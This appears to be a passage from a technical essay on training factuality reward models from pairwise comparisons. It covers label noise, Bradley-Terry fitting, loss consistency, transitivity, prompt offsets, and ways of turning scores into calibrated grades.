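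The share of correct labels can be estimated by assuming that the accuracy of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution and that a judge picks the more accurate of two outputs with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their accuracy and $\beta$ is the judge's skill. Under these assumptions, the share depends only on $\beta^2$ times the variance in accuracy.

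| Skill squared times spread | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

(The figures fit the formula if the variance is that of the gap between two outputs. Sun and colleagues define it as the variance of a single output's accuracy, which is half as large.)

In the last row, the judge is right 96% of the time when two outputs differ by one standard deviation. Yet 16% of the labels are wrong, because two random outputs are often much closer than that. Better judges and wider gaps between outputs improve the labels in the same way.

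Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that close pairs are a serious problem. They used existing reward models as simulated judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained on the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, the resulting scorers were often useless for picking good answers. Pairs drawn at random had gaps almost as small. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that nearly identical summaries are the most instructive, but their labels came from automatic metrics that agreed with each other. Close pairs are valuable if their labels are reliable, so it makes sense to get them from ladders and to give human judges pairs with wider gaps.

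#### Why a small majority is enough

Suppose judges are right about a pair with probability $q$. A scorer that orders the pair correctly agrees with the next judge with probability $q$, and one that orders it wrongly agrees with probability $1-q$. The wrong order therefore lowers expected agreement by $2q-1$. If $q$ is above one half for every pair, the true order has the highest possible expected agreement with the judges, even if the judges are wrong 40% of the time.

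A scorer can agree with judges nearly as often as possible and still misorder many pairs. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on average and the scorer agrees with 78% of new judgements, two points below the best possible. Misordering a pair on which judges are 90% reliable lowers expected agreement on that pair from 0.9 to 0.1, so at most $0.02/0.8 = 2.5\%$ of all pairs can be misordered ones of this kind. If judges are only 55% reliable, the drop is just 0.1, so up to 20% of all pairs could be misordered. The mistakes can therefore be concentrated among close pairs, which are the hardest for a graded scorer to order.

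Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee, but it requires much cleaner labels. Suppose a scorer agrees with at least $1-\delta\varepsilon$ of the judgements, where $\varepsilon$ is below 0.15. Suppose also that judges are right with probability at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 - 3\varepsilon + 1} + \varepsilon$ on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs. Then the scorer puts at least $1 - 4\varepsilon - \kappa - \delta$ of pairs in the true order. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the scorer must agree with 99.5% of the judgements and the judges must be right 97.3% of the time. Even then, the guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs is only 70% minus $\kappa$. A ladder could meet these requirements, but human comparisons with a fifth of the labels wrong can't, because no scorer can predict random mistakes.

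Both arguments fail if judges are wrong more often than right about some recognisable kind of pair. The assumption that judges' accuracy depends only on the gap rules this out, but crowd workers in a study by Hosking and colleagues found the fewest errors in the style that actually contained the most. If judges are right about 85% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs that contain a hedged true statement and a confident false one, their average accuracy still looks good, but a scorer that can recognise confidence will learn the wrong order for the hedged and confident pairs.

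#### A simpler method for noisy labels

Sun and colleagues also tried training without pairs. They labelled each output "won" or "lost", trained a classifier on single outputs, and used its log-odds as the score. They varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, with 40,000 comparisons each time. The scorers trained with the pairwise loss were better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers were better when more were wrong.

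The classifier ignores the opponent, so a mediocre text that beat a terrible one counts as a winner. This should matter less when opponents are random than when the developer chooses them. The models tested were also small and trained on fixed embeddings (vectors that a language model computes for a text), so the result may not hold when the whole network is trained. The pairwise loss remains the obvious choice for ladders, but the classifier is an easy alternative to try when labels come from a crowd or a weak checker.

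### Comparisons that link the texts

A comparison graph has a point for each text and a line between any two texts that judges have compared. It is connected if you can get from any point to any other along the lines. Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the gap within either pair, so the loss stays the same, and the data can't determine whether A is better than C. Shah and colleagues assume a connected graph throughout their analysis because no method can recover the scores without one.

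Even when the comparison graph is connected, the error in the scores depends on its shape. With $n$ comparisons spread evenly over $d$ texts, the total squared error grows as $d^2/n$ if judges compare every pair, or if they compare every text with one central text. If judges only compare neighbours in a chain, the error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ in the worst case, because the uncertainty adds up along the chain. The same is true if only one compared pair links two tight clusters of texts.

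Those rates describe long lists, while a prompt usually has only a few outputs. For direct measurements of the gap between two texts, the error is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda$ over the non-zero eigenvalues $\lambda$ of a matrix that describes the graph, its scaled Laplacian. Shah and colleagues conjecture that comparisons follow the same pattern. Working out the sum for the same total number of judgements gives these errors, relative to comparing all pairs:

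| Which pairs judges compare | 4 outputs | 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every output with one reference | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The design makes a modest difference with four outputs, but with ten, a chain needs nearly four times as many judgements to reach the same precision.

Even on a connected graph, scores can grow without limit if one group of texts wins every comparison against the rest, as they can for a scorer that gets every training pair right. This always happens on ladders, where every comparison is one-sided, but it affects only the sizes of the gaps between scores. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) shows that whether a best fit exists depends on both the shape of the graph and how close the win rates are to 0 or 1.

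#### Why a network needs fewer comparisons

Fitting a separate score to each text takes a lot of data. To estimate $N$ scores from random comparisons, the number of comparisons has to grow at least as fast as $N\log N$, according to Sun and colleagues, and the best known methods use about $N\log^3 N$. A public ranking of chatbots had enough data, with 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or about 26,000 per model. Reward-model data typically contain only $N/2$ comparisons, because each text occurs once. For the 4,000 outputs of 1,000 prompts, that is 2,000 comparisons, whereas $N\log N$ is about 33,000. These comparisons also form 2,000 separate pairs, with no chain of comparisons linking one pair to another.

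A network can still learn from such data because it doesn't fit a separate score to each text. It computes every score from features of the text and its source, using the same weights. A toy version has just three features, which count the wrong dates, wrong names and reversed decisions:

$$f(y) = -(w_{\text{date}}\,n_{\text{date}} + w_{\text{name}}\,n_{\text{name}} + w_{\text{rev}}\,n_{\text{rev}}).$$

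The 2,000 comparisons now have to determine only three numbers, and a comparison about Aldery helps score a summary of a football match. Statisticians have fitted models of this type since the 1970s. With fixed features, the task is logistic regression on the differences between two texts' features.

The comparisons then have to link the features instead of the texts. Ladders show that all three weights are positive, but only comparisons between different types of error can show whether $w_{\text{rev}} > w_{\text{date}} + w_{\text{name}}$, the condition for ranking C above D.

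Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the logistic loss converges to the true scores, up to a constant, if accuracy is a smooth function of the embedding. The proof doesn't help in choosing a sample size. In one of the less favourable cases it covers, with embeddings of 2,000 numbers, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2001}$, so halving it would take about $2^{2001}$ times as much data. Networks learn much faster than this in practice, presumably because accuracy depends on far fewer features.

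Sharing features can also reverse a preference that every judge holds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that this can happen when judges differ and the scorer, a weighted sum of fixed features, is trained by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The same weights have to serve all the comparisons, so improving the fit on some pairs can reverse one on which all judges agree. A large network that learns its own features has more freedom to avoid this.

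### A loss that suits the data

Training minimises a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, because agreement with the judges changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Statisticians call a substitute consistent if minimising it with unlimited data also produces the best possible order. Two well-known proofs seem to contradict each other on whether the logistic loss is consistent.

#### Ranking from two kinds of label

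In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) study data in which each text has a verdict, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". A text $y$ gets the verdict "accurate" with probability $\eta(y)$, and the ideal scorer ranks texts by $\eta$. Each training pair contains one text with each verdict. Gao and Zhou prove that the logistic loss achieves the ideal ranking and that the hinge loss can fail to.

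The reason is that the gaps have to add up. For a single pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the gap equals the difference between the two texts' log-odds, $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If P and Q should be 0.41 apart and Q and R 0.69 apart, then P and R should be 1.10 apart, which is exactly the sum. One set of scores can therefore be ideal for every pair at once. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss is lowest for each pair when the gap is exactly 1, however small the difference in $\eta$. Three texts can't all be 1 apart, so some pair has to give way. These probabilities meet the conditions of the proof:

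| Text | Chance of the verdict "accurate" | Best logistic score | Best hinge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 0.00 | 0 |
| Q | 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| R | 75% | 1.10 | 1 |

If all three texts are equally common, the hinge scores in the table have a total loss of 1.050 (leaving out a constant factor). Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would put the texts in the right order but have a higher loss of 1.075. So even with unlimited data, minimizing the hinge loss gives P and Q the same score.

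Gao and Zhou also show that the hinge loss becomes consistent if its corner is rounded off or if the labels have no noise. The plain hinge loss is therefore less of a worry on ladders than on human judgements. Noise also weakens the guarantee for the logistic loss. If the average loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the extra share of misordered pairs is at most 1.4% with noise-free labels and at most 20% with noisy ones.

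#### Ranking from general preferences

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, allow any pattern of preferences, without assuming that verdicts underlie them. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest judgements is then NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no loss that is easy to minimise can always find it. The hard cases involve cycles, but the paper also proves that common convex losses, with or without a margin, can fail even when the preferences have a clear order and little noise.

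One of their counterexamples has three outputs. Call them A, B and C, though they are not the Aldery summaries.

| Pair | Share of all comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | A always wins |
| B and C | 1% | B always wins |
| A and C | 74% | A wins 68% of the time |

The only sensible order is A, B, C. Minimising the logistic loss instead puts B last, with scores of 0.79 for A, 0 for C and −2.47 for B, although B has never lost to C. The data contain a lot of evidence that B is far below A and that C is only slightly below A, and this outweighs B's few wins over C.

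These data have low noise as Duchi and colleagues define it, because A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C combined. A's lead over C is the share of all comparisons in which A beats C minus the share in which C beats A, and the other leads are calculated the same way. A leads B by 25 points, B leads C by 1, and A leads C by 26.

The two proofs don't conflict, because verdicts produce a special kind of preference. If P and Q have different verdicts, the probability that P is the accurate one is

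$$\frac{\eta_P(1-\eta_Q)}{\eta_P(1-\eta_Q) + \eta_Q(1-\eta_P)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\eta_P}{1-\eta_P} - \log\frac{\eta_Q}{1-\eta_Q}\right).$$

That is the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds as scores. Data made from independent verdicts always follow it, so the logistic loss always fits them. Comparisons that people make directly between texts may not follow it. In the counterexample, A always beats B and B always beats C, so the model predicts that A always beats C, but A beats C only 68% of the time.

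#### An output that beats both others and comes second

Uneven numbers of comparisons make the failure worse, but it can happen without them. Suppose judges compare each pair equally often, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. This could easily happen if B and C are nearly identical drafts, so that most judges notice C's extra error, while A is worded quite differently and is hard to compare with either.

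At the minimum of the logistic loss, its slope in each score is zero, which means that each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry scores therefore rank outputs by total wins:

| Output | Wins against the other two | Total | Bradley-Terry score |
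|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.17 |
| C | 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

B comes first in the learned order, although most judges prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. More data in the same proportions won't change this, but A comes first if B and C are compared less than half as often as each of the other pairs. The winner therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, which is unrelated to accuracy.

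Ranking by total wins is an old voting method called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people prefer red to green to blue and three prefer blue to red to green. Red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red ranks first even though a majority puts blue first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that near-copies of an option can change the winner. In the example with A, B and C, adding a copy of C would increase B's lead over A from 0.1 wins to 0.4, and removing C would put A first. Sampling many drafts with the same flaw can therefore change the order of the better drafts.

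The condition that rules this out is strong stochastic transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains it intuitively: if one item truly ranks above another, it should do at least as well against any third item. When A ranks above B and B above C, this means

$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\; P(B \succ C)\}.$$

In the example, strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists two weaker versions. Moderate transitivity replaces the maximum with the minimum, and weak transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The example satisfies both, so neither is enough to guarantee that total wins give the right order. Strong transitivity does guarantee it, as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise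 Comparisons* (2015) points out.

If each text has its own score and data are unlimited, the cases are:

| Judges' preferences | Is there a clear order? | Does the logistic loss find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a cycle | No | – |
| Are only weakly or moderately transitive | Yes | Not always |
| Are strongly transitive | Yes | Yes, if judges compare all pairs equally often |
| Follow the Bradley-Terry model | Yes | Yes, if the comparisons link all the texts |

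#### Combining the judgements first

Duchi and colleagues propose a remedy: combine all the judgements of a pair before training. If $s_{ij}$ is the average preference for text $i$ over text $j$, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} \max(0,\; s_{ij} - s_{ji})\;\phi(f_i - f_j),$$

where $\phi$ can be the logistic loss. Each pair now contributes only in the direction that most judges chose. For A, B and C, the weights are 0.2 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. If the scores are in the order A, B, C, widening the gaps brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. If any pair is in the wrong order, the loss is at least 0.693 times that pair's weight. The right order therefore wins as long as the combined preferences contain no cycle. They needn't be strongly transitive, and the low-noise requirement isn't necessary either.

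The drawback is that every pair needs several judges, each of whom has to check both texts. In this example, a majority verdict of three isn't enough. It raises A's chance of beating B only from 60% to 65%, and B still averages slightly more wins, 1.32 to A's 1.30. With five judges, A leads by 1.37 to 1.31. It makes sense to use several judges only for the types of pair that cause trouble. Combining verdicts also discards the difference between a 60% majority and a 90% one, except as a weight, so the resulting score gaps no longer correspond to probabilities.

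*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that reward-model training follows majority preferences when each pair has a single evaluator, since the same pair can't then receive opposing labels. But if judges would split 60 to 40 on a pair, a single label is still wrong 40% of the time. A network trained on thousands of similar pairs also pools their labels through its shared features, so conflicting labels become a problem again.

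### Checks on real data

A developer can test most of these conditions on a few hundred judgements. Some pairs should have known answers, to catch mistakes that all the judges make, and the developer should measure accuracy on these separately for each kind of pair.

The cycle rate is how often the three comparisons among three texts contradict each other. Judges can answer the three pairs in eight ways, only six of which fit an order, as follows from the counts in *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2011). Random answers therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time. Judges have to see the pairs separately, because a judge who ranks all three texts at once can't produce a cycle. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the cycle rate is $p(1-p)$, or 16% for $p = 0.8$. With 300 sets of three texts, the standard error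 is about two percentage points.

If judges who see a pair again give the same answer with probability $a$, random mistakes alone should produce a cycle rate of about $(1-a)/2$, or less if the widest gaps are easiest to judge. A much higher rate means that something besides random mistakes is causing cycles. In the example with A, B and C, independent judges would agree 62% of the time, so random mistakes would produce a cycle rate of at most 19%, but the actual rate would be 24%.

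Measuring how often judges agree with themselves and with each other helps separate unclear instructions from noise. The three judges of C, D and F would each repeat their own answers every time, but any two of them would agree on only one pair in three. Judges who disagree in this way need clearer instructions. If judges disagree with themselves as often as with each other, the problem is noise, and more judgements or wider gaps between the compared items will help.

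The developer can check connectivity by starting from one output of each prompt and following the comparisons to see whether they reach all of that prompt's other outputs. For a network, a table of how often each type of error is compared with each other type is more informative. If the cell for "reversed decision against two minor errors" is empty, the scorer's order of C and D is a guess.

The last check compares the scorer's predictions with judgements on held-out pairs. The developer groups the pairs by score gap and compares each group's average predicted win rate for the higher-scoring output, $\sigma(\text{gap})$, with the actual rate. If pairs with a predicted rate of 90% have an actual rate of 75%, the gaps are too wide, but the order may still be right. If the higher-scoring output wins less than half the time, the order is wrong for that group. With 200 pairs per group, the standard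 error of the actual rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

Grouping by gap alone can hide mistakes. For A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry scores compare with the judgements as follows:

| Pair | Gap | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.15 | 54% | 40% |
| A over C | 1.03 | 74% | 60% |
| B over C | 1.17 | 76% | 90% |

The last two pairs have similar gaps, so they would fall into the same group. Their errors would cancel out there, leaving the predicted and actual averages both at 75%. Splitting each group by how much wording the two texts share would separate the two pairs and show that judges find texts with different wording much harder to compare.

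## Turning an order into grades that hold across prompts

A scorer that correctly orders the drafts for one prompt can pick the best of them. A rule such as publishing every summary that scores above 3 also requires a 3 to mean the same thing for every article, and training on comparisons doesn't ensure this. The gap between two scores measures how often judges agree on which text is more accurate, not how much more accurate it is. The general level of the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

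### What a score gap means

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring text. If 75% of judges prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap that fits best is $\log 3 = 1.10$. At 90% the gap is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. Doubling a gap squares the odds but does not necessarily double the number of errors.

Agreement among judges depends on how easy an error is to notice as well as how serious it is. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose could kill someone, but if it is so easy to miss that only 60% of judges pick the correct text, the gap is 0.41. If 95% of judges pick the correct text over one that gets a famous politician's name wrong, the gap is 2.94, about seven times as wide.

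The gaps between scores also depend on the judges' skill, $\beta$. If judges choose correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ when two texts differ in factuality by $\Delta$, the scorer learns a gap of $\beta\Delta$, so doubling $\beta$ doubles the gap for the same texts. Careless judging limits how wide the gaps can be. If judges click at random on one pair in ten, they choose correctly on even the most obvious pair only 95% of the time, and the widest gap that fits their answers is 2.94.

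Wide gaps are also hard to estimate. An increase in agreement from 75% to 76% widens the gap by 0.05, while an increase from 98% to 99% widens it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in quality if the size of the gaps matters.

On a corruption ladder, the gap between two texts' scores never settles at a fixed value, because the better text wins every comparison. Suppose A and B start with equal scores and each training step moves both scores directly, with a step size of 1. The gap is about 5.3 after 100 steps, 7.6 after 1,000 and 9.9 after 10,000, whether the error is a wrong date or a reversed decision. In a real network, the gap also depends on settings such as the learning rate, so its size doesn't measure the amount of error.

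*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that even well-behaved gaps give no information about one text on its own. Putting a score of 2 through the logistic function gives 0.88, which is the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the text to another one for the same prompt with a score of 0, not the chance that the text is accurate. The prediction may also be wrong. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy usually, but not always, predict preferences with more realistic probabilities.

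### The prompt offset

Suppose a scorer gives two outputs for one prompt scores of 2 and 1, and two outputs for another prompt scores of 5 and 4. Both gaps are 1, so each pair has a logistic loss of 0.313. Subtracting 3 from both scores for the second prompt lowers them to 2 and 1 without changing the loss. But both outputs passed a threshold of 3 before the subtraction, and neither passes afterwards.

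Adding any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the score $f(x, y)$ changes neither the loss, the pairwise accuracy, nor the choice of the best draft. Every comparison is between two outputs for the same prompt, so the offset cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read the raw score of a model trained this way as an absolute measurement.

Asking judges how much better one output is doesn't remove the offset. The ordinal method of Afsharrad and colleagues learns from seven degrees of preference, but it still uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

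In practice the offsets aren't completely arbitrary, because the same network computes all the scores. If it has learned to mark down names that don't occur in the source, it will do so for every article. But it may also give higher scores to everything written about a familiar topic, and comparisons within a prompt can't correct that. Only an experiment can show how much of the offset is useful.

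### Selecting outputs across prompts

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran such experiments for helpfulness. They pool outputs from many prompts, keep a fixed share with the highest scores (usually the top 30%), and average the quality labels of those kept. They separately report how accurately the scores order outputs within each prompt.

The main test set, from HelpSteer, had 378 prompts with four answers each. Annotators had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The protocol kept 454 of the 1,512 answers, or 30%. Picking them at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and picking the highest-rated ones would give 3.73. When six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters picked the answers, the averages were between 3.20 and 3.33.

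#### Training with the right averages

The first experiment tested whether a scorer selects better answers if it learns each prompt's average rating. For the $n$ answers to a prompt, let $e_i$ be the score of answer $i$ minus its rating. The usual squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error, $\bar r$ the average score and $\bar h$ the average rating. The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, and the second is the error in the prompt's level. One group of models trained on both parts. A second group trained with the averages shuffled, so that each prompt got another prompt's $\bar h$. A third trained on the first part alone, which leaves the offset as free as a pairwise loss does.

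Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models of two sizes on 5,239 prompts, five times for each condition, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts.

| Model size | Gain in rating over no averages | Gain over shuffled averages | Pairwise accuracy, correct averages | Pairwise accuracy, no averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.095 | 0.122 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.118 | 0.111 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

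The models trained without averages ordered answers within prompts best but selected worse answers from the pool. The differences in selected quality are small on a scale from 0 to 4, but they had the same sign in all five runs at both sizes. The shuffled averages, used as a control, would also have worked if any target for the average were enough, for example by keeping the scores in a sensible range.

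A second set of models was trained on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, a later collection. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with correct averages selected answers rated 0.180 points higher than the answers selected by models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Part of this gain may come from ordering answers better within prompts, because in this experiment the models with correct averages also had higher pairwise accuracy than the two controls.

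#### Subtracting the averages

The second experiment used the six existing reward models unchanged. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference answers, averaged the model's scores for them, and subtracted this average from its scores for the four rated answers. This kept the order within each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the model with the largest drop, half of the selected answers changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

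Subtraction did so much damage because some prompts had better answers than others, and it puts a prompt with four good answers level with a prompt with four bad ones. With subtraction, each of the six models had between 29 and 102 fewer selected answers from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers.

The three models trained only on pairs lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, while the three trained on ratings lost 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15. So the offsets of pairwise models can contain a good deal of information about quality, even though the training loss doesn't require it. Some of that information may come from familiarity with the data, since the training data for the model that lost most came from a pool that included HelpSteer.

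The human ratings also leave much of the offsets unexplained. On HelpSteer2, human ratings varied almost entirely within prompts, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much each model could gain by keeping its own order but taking a different number of answers from each prompt. Choosing those numbers with hindsight would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points, and correcting the order as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. The order within prompts was therefore a small part of the problem, although both figures overstate the achievable gains because choosing with hindsight also exploits noise in the ratings, and each answer had only one annotator.

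#### What carries over to factuality

The arithmetic of the offset is the same whatever the scores measure, but subtracting averages does more harm when prompts differ more in average quality, and for factuality they probably differ a lot. A language model makes few mistakes about a world-famous bridge and many about one in Aldery. A scorer that gives both prompts the same average score would accept too many false statements about Aldery.

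The sizes of the effects won't apply to factuality scoring. Even the closest test measured how much of the important content summaries of news articles included, not their accuracy. In that test, subtracting averages lowered the result for five of the six models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better selection also may not lead to better systems, since a preliminary experiment that fine-tuned language models on the selected answers found no difference.

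Training with correct averages suggests that comparisons can supply the order within each prompt, while an automatic checker can supply the prompt's level as the average share of supported claims over several outputs. Averaging cancels some of the checker's random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as counting a reversed main claim as just one error.

### Comparing outputs to different prompts

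The most direct remedy is to compare outputs across prompts, so that the data determine the offsets. Sun and colleagues argue for such comparisons because they also produce better labels. Two outputs for different prompts usually differ more in quality than two for the same prompt, because the prompts' averages differ too, and wider gaps are easier to judge. If the averages vary as much as the outputs within a prompt do, the variance of the gap doubles. Under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier, judges who would label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly would then label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

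One experiment used simulated judges to test whether comparing outputs across prompts trains a better scorer. It sampled two outputs per prompt from each of six language models. The judge compared either the two outputs for the same prompt or two outputs drawn at random from the whole set. Each scorer learned from 40,000 judgements and then picked the best of 500 new answers to each test prompt. Scorers trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their advantage was largest when the outputs for a prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and the worst of ten outputs.

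These results don't show that cross-prompt pairs fix the offset. Picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt tests only the order within that prompt. In addition, the simulated judges were existing reward models, which compare two outputs by subtracting one score from the other. If those models were trained on same-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually are, their cross-prompt comparisons included the arbitrary offsets that cross-prompt pairs are meant to remove.

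People find it hard to compare the factuality of texts written for different prompts. Suppose a judge has to choose between Summary B, which has one wrong date, and a 300-word biography with two minor mistakes. B has fewer errors, but the biography has fewer per claim. The judge needs a rule for length, a way to weigh a wrong date about a bridge against a wrong job title, and enough knowledge of both subjects to check them. There is also more to check, because the texts don't overlap and the judge has to check each in full against a different source.

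Some of these comparisons are easy, such as one between a fully accurate summary of one article and a summary that reverses the main point of another. A developer could restrict cross-prompt pairs to texts of similar length and type, tell judges whether to consider the number or the share of false claims, and let them answer "cannot judge". A pilot with repeated pairs would show whether judges' answers are more consistent than random guesses.

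Language models can compare answers to different questions in bulk. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model to compare training examples, each containing a different question and a worked answer. The criteria were, in order, correctness, quality of reasoning, efficiency and difficulty of the problem. Each example took part in seven comparisons, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Seven comparisons were enough for a stable ranking, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, and this one mixes correctness with difficulty. A factuality scorer would need a judge that considers only accuracy and has the evidence for both texts.

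### Anchors with known errors

An anchor is a text whose errors the developer already knows, such as the verified text at the top of a ladder. Anchors can remove the offset without comparisons between different subjects.

A scorer might give two outputs scores of 2 and 1 on one prompt, and two outputs scores of 5 and 4 on another. If the first pair has zero errors and one error, and the second pair has three and four, the scorer orders both pairs correctly. But if each error lowers the score by one point, an error-free text would score 2 on the first prompt and 8 on the second, an offset of 6.

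| Output | Errors | Raw score | Minus the prompt's average | Minus the error-free anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, better | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First prompt, worse | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Second prompt, better | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Second prompt, worse | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | −4 |

Subtracting the average makes the two prompts look equally good, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the harm this causes. Subtracting the score of an error-free anchor puts all four outputs in the right order, because the anchor is equally accurate on both prompts. Adding a second anchor with a known number of errors could show how much an error lowers the score on that prompt, although this varies with the type of error.

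A developer can use ladders to build anchors into training. The verified texts at the top of two ladders are both fully accurate, so the developer can add them to the data as a tie, even though they are about different subjects. Training on the tie pulls their scores together, which reduces any offset between the two prompts. An error-free text from one ladder should also beat every damaged text from another. Two damaged texts from different ladders can't be safely ranked by their number of errors, because one serious error may outweigh two small ones.

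These cross-prompt pairs require no work beyond the original verification. They give a network thousands of examples of what "no errors" should score, though they don't guarantee that it will have no offset on new prompts. The logic is sound, but there is still no evidence from real factuality scorers.

Anchors are harder to find when the scorer is in use. For summaries, a sentence copied from the source could serve as one, since it is accurate by construction. But automatic checkers tend to favour copied wording, and a scorer with the same bias would score the copied sentence too high, making accurate paraphrases look inaccurate by comparison. For open-ended questions, someone would have to write a verified answer to each one, which is the manual work an automatic scorer is meant to avoid.

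### Fitting grades to a small rated sample

If a developer can collect a few hundred ratings, the simplest way to get grades is to fit a function from scores to ratings that never decreases. Isotonic regression does this by averaging neighbouring ratings that are in the wrong order. Suppose five texts, listed from lowest to highest score, have ratings of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The second and third ratings are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, which gives grades of 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5.

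Platt scaling is a smoother method with only two parameters. It fits $\sigma(af + b)$ to yes/no outcomes, such as whether a text is free of errors. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used it to turn the gap between two scores into a confidence that the higher-scoring answer is better, fitting $a$ and $b$ on half of the data and testing on the other half. Platt scaling needs fewer ratings than isotonic regression, but it assumes a sigmoid curve.

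With 200 ratings in five groups of 40, the share of error-free texts in a group has a standard error of up to eight percentage points. That is precise enough to separate good texts from bad ones, but not to make fine distinctions. At the $4 per text that Min and colleagues paid, checking all 200 would cost about $800.

The 200 texts should come from 200 different prompts. Outputs for the same prompt share its offset, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If their errors correlate at 0.5, 200 texts from 50 prompts give as much information as 80 texts from separate prompts.

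But an increasing function can't remove an offset. In the example above, the error-free output scores 2 and the one with three errors scores 5, so every increasing function gives the second a higher grade. The fitted grades are right on average over the sampled prompts but can be badly wrong for a particular prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to correct this by giving the fit a second input, the average score of the prompt's reference answers. The answers selected this way were no better than those selected with raw scores.

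### Cut-offs

Many applications need a few named grades instead of a number. Cui and colleagues made five grades by cutting their scores at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles, so the lowest grade got 10% of the examples and the highest 15%. They didn't tune the cut-offs.

Percentiles require no ratings, and they stay the same if a different training run stretches all the scores. But they only measure a text's position in the pool. If every summary in a pool of 1,000 contains a serious error, 150 of them still get the top grade. If a developer switches to a much better language model and recalculates the percentiles, the distribution of grades won't improve.

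Keeping the cut-offs from a fixed reference pool solves the second problem, because new texts can then all get the top grade. But the grades then depend on how well scores carry over from one collection to another. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of answers for five of the six models.

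A larger share isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new collection may contain better answers. A separate cut-off was meant to limit the share of unhelpful answers. That share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models but not for the other two, and detecting this required ratings from the new collection. A developer who uses fixed cut-offs should therefore have a few dozen texts near each one checked whenever the type of text or the language model changes.

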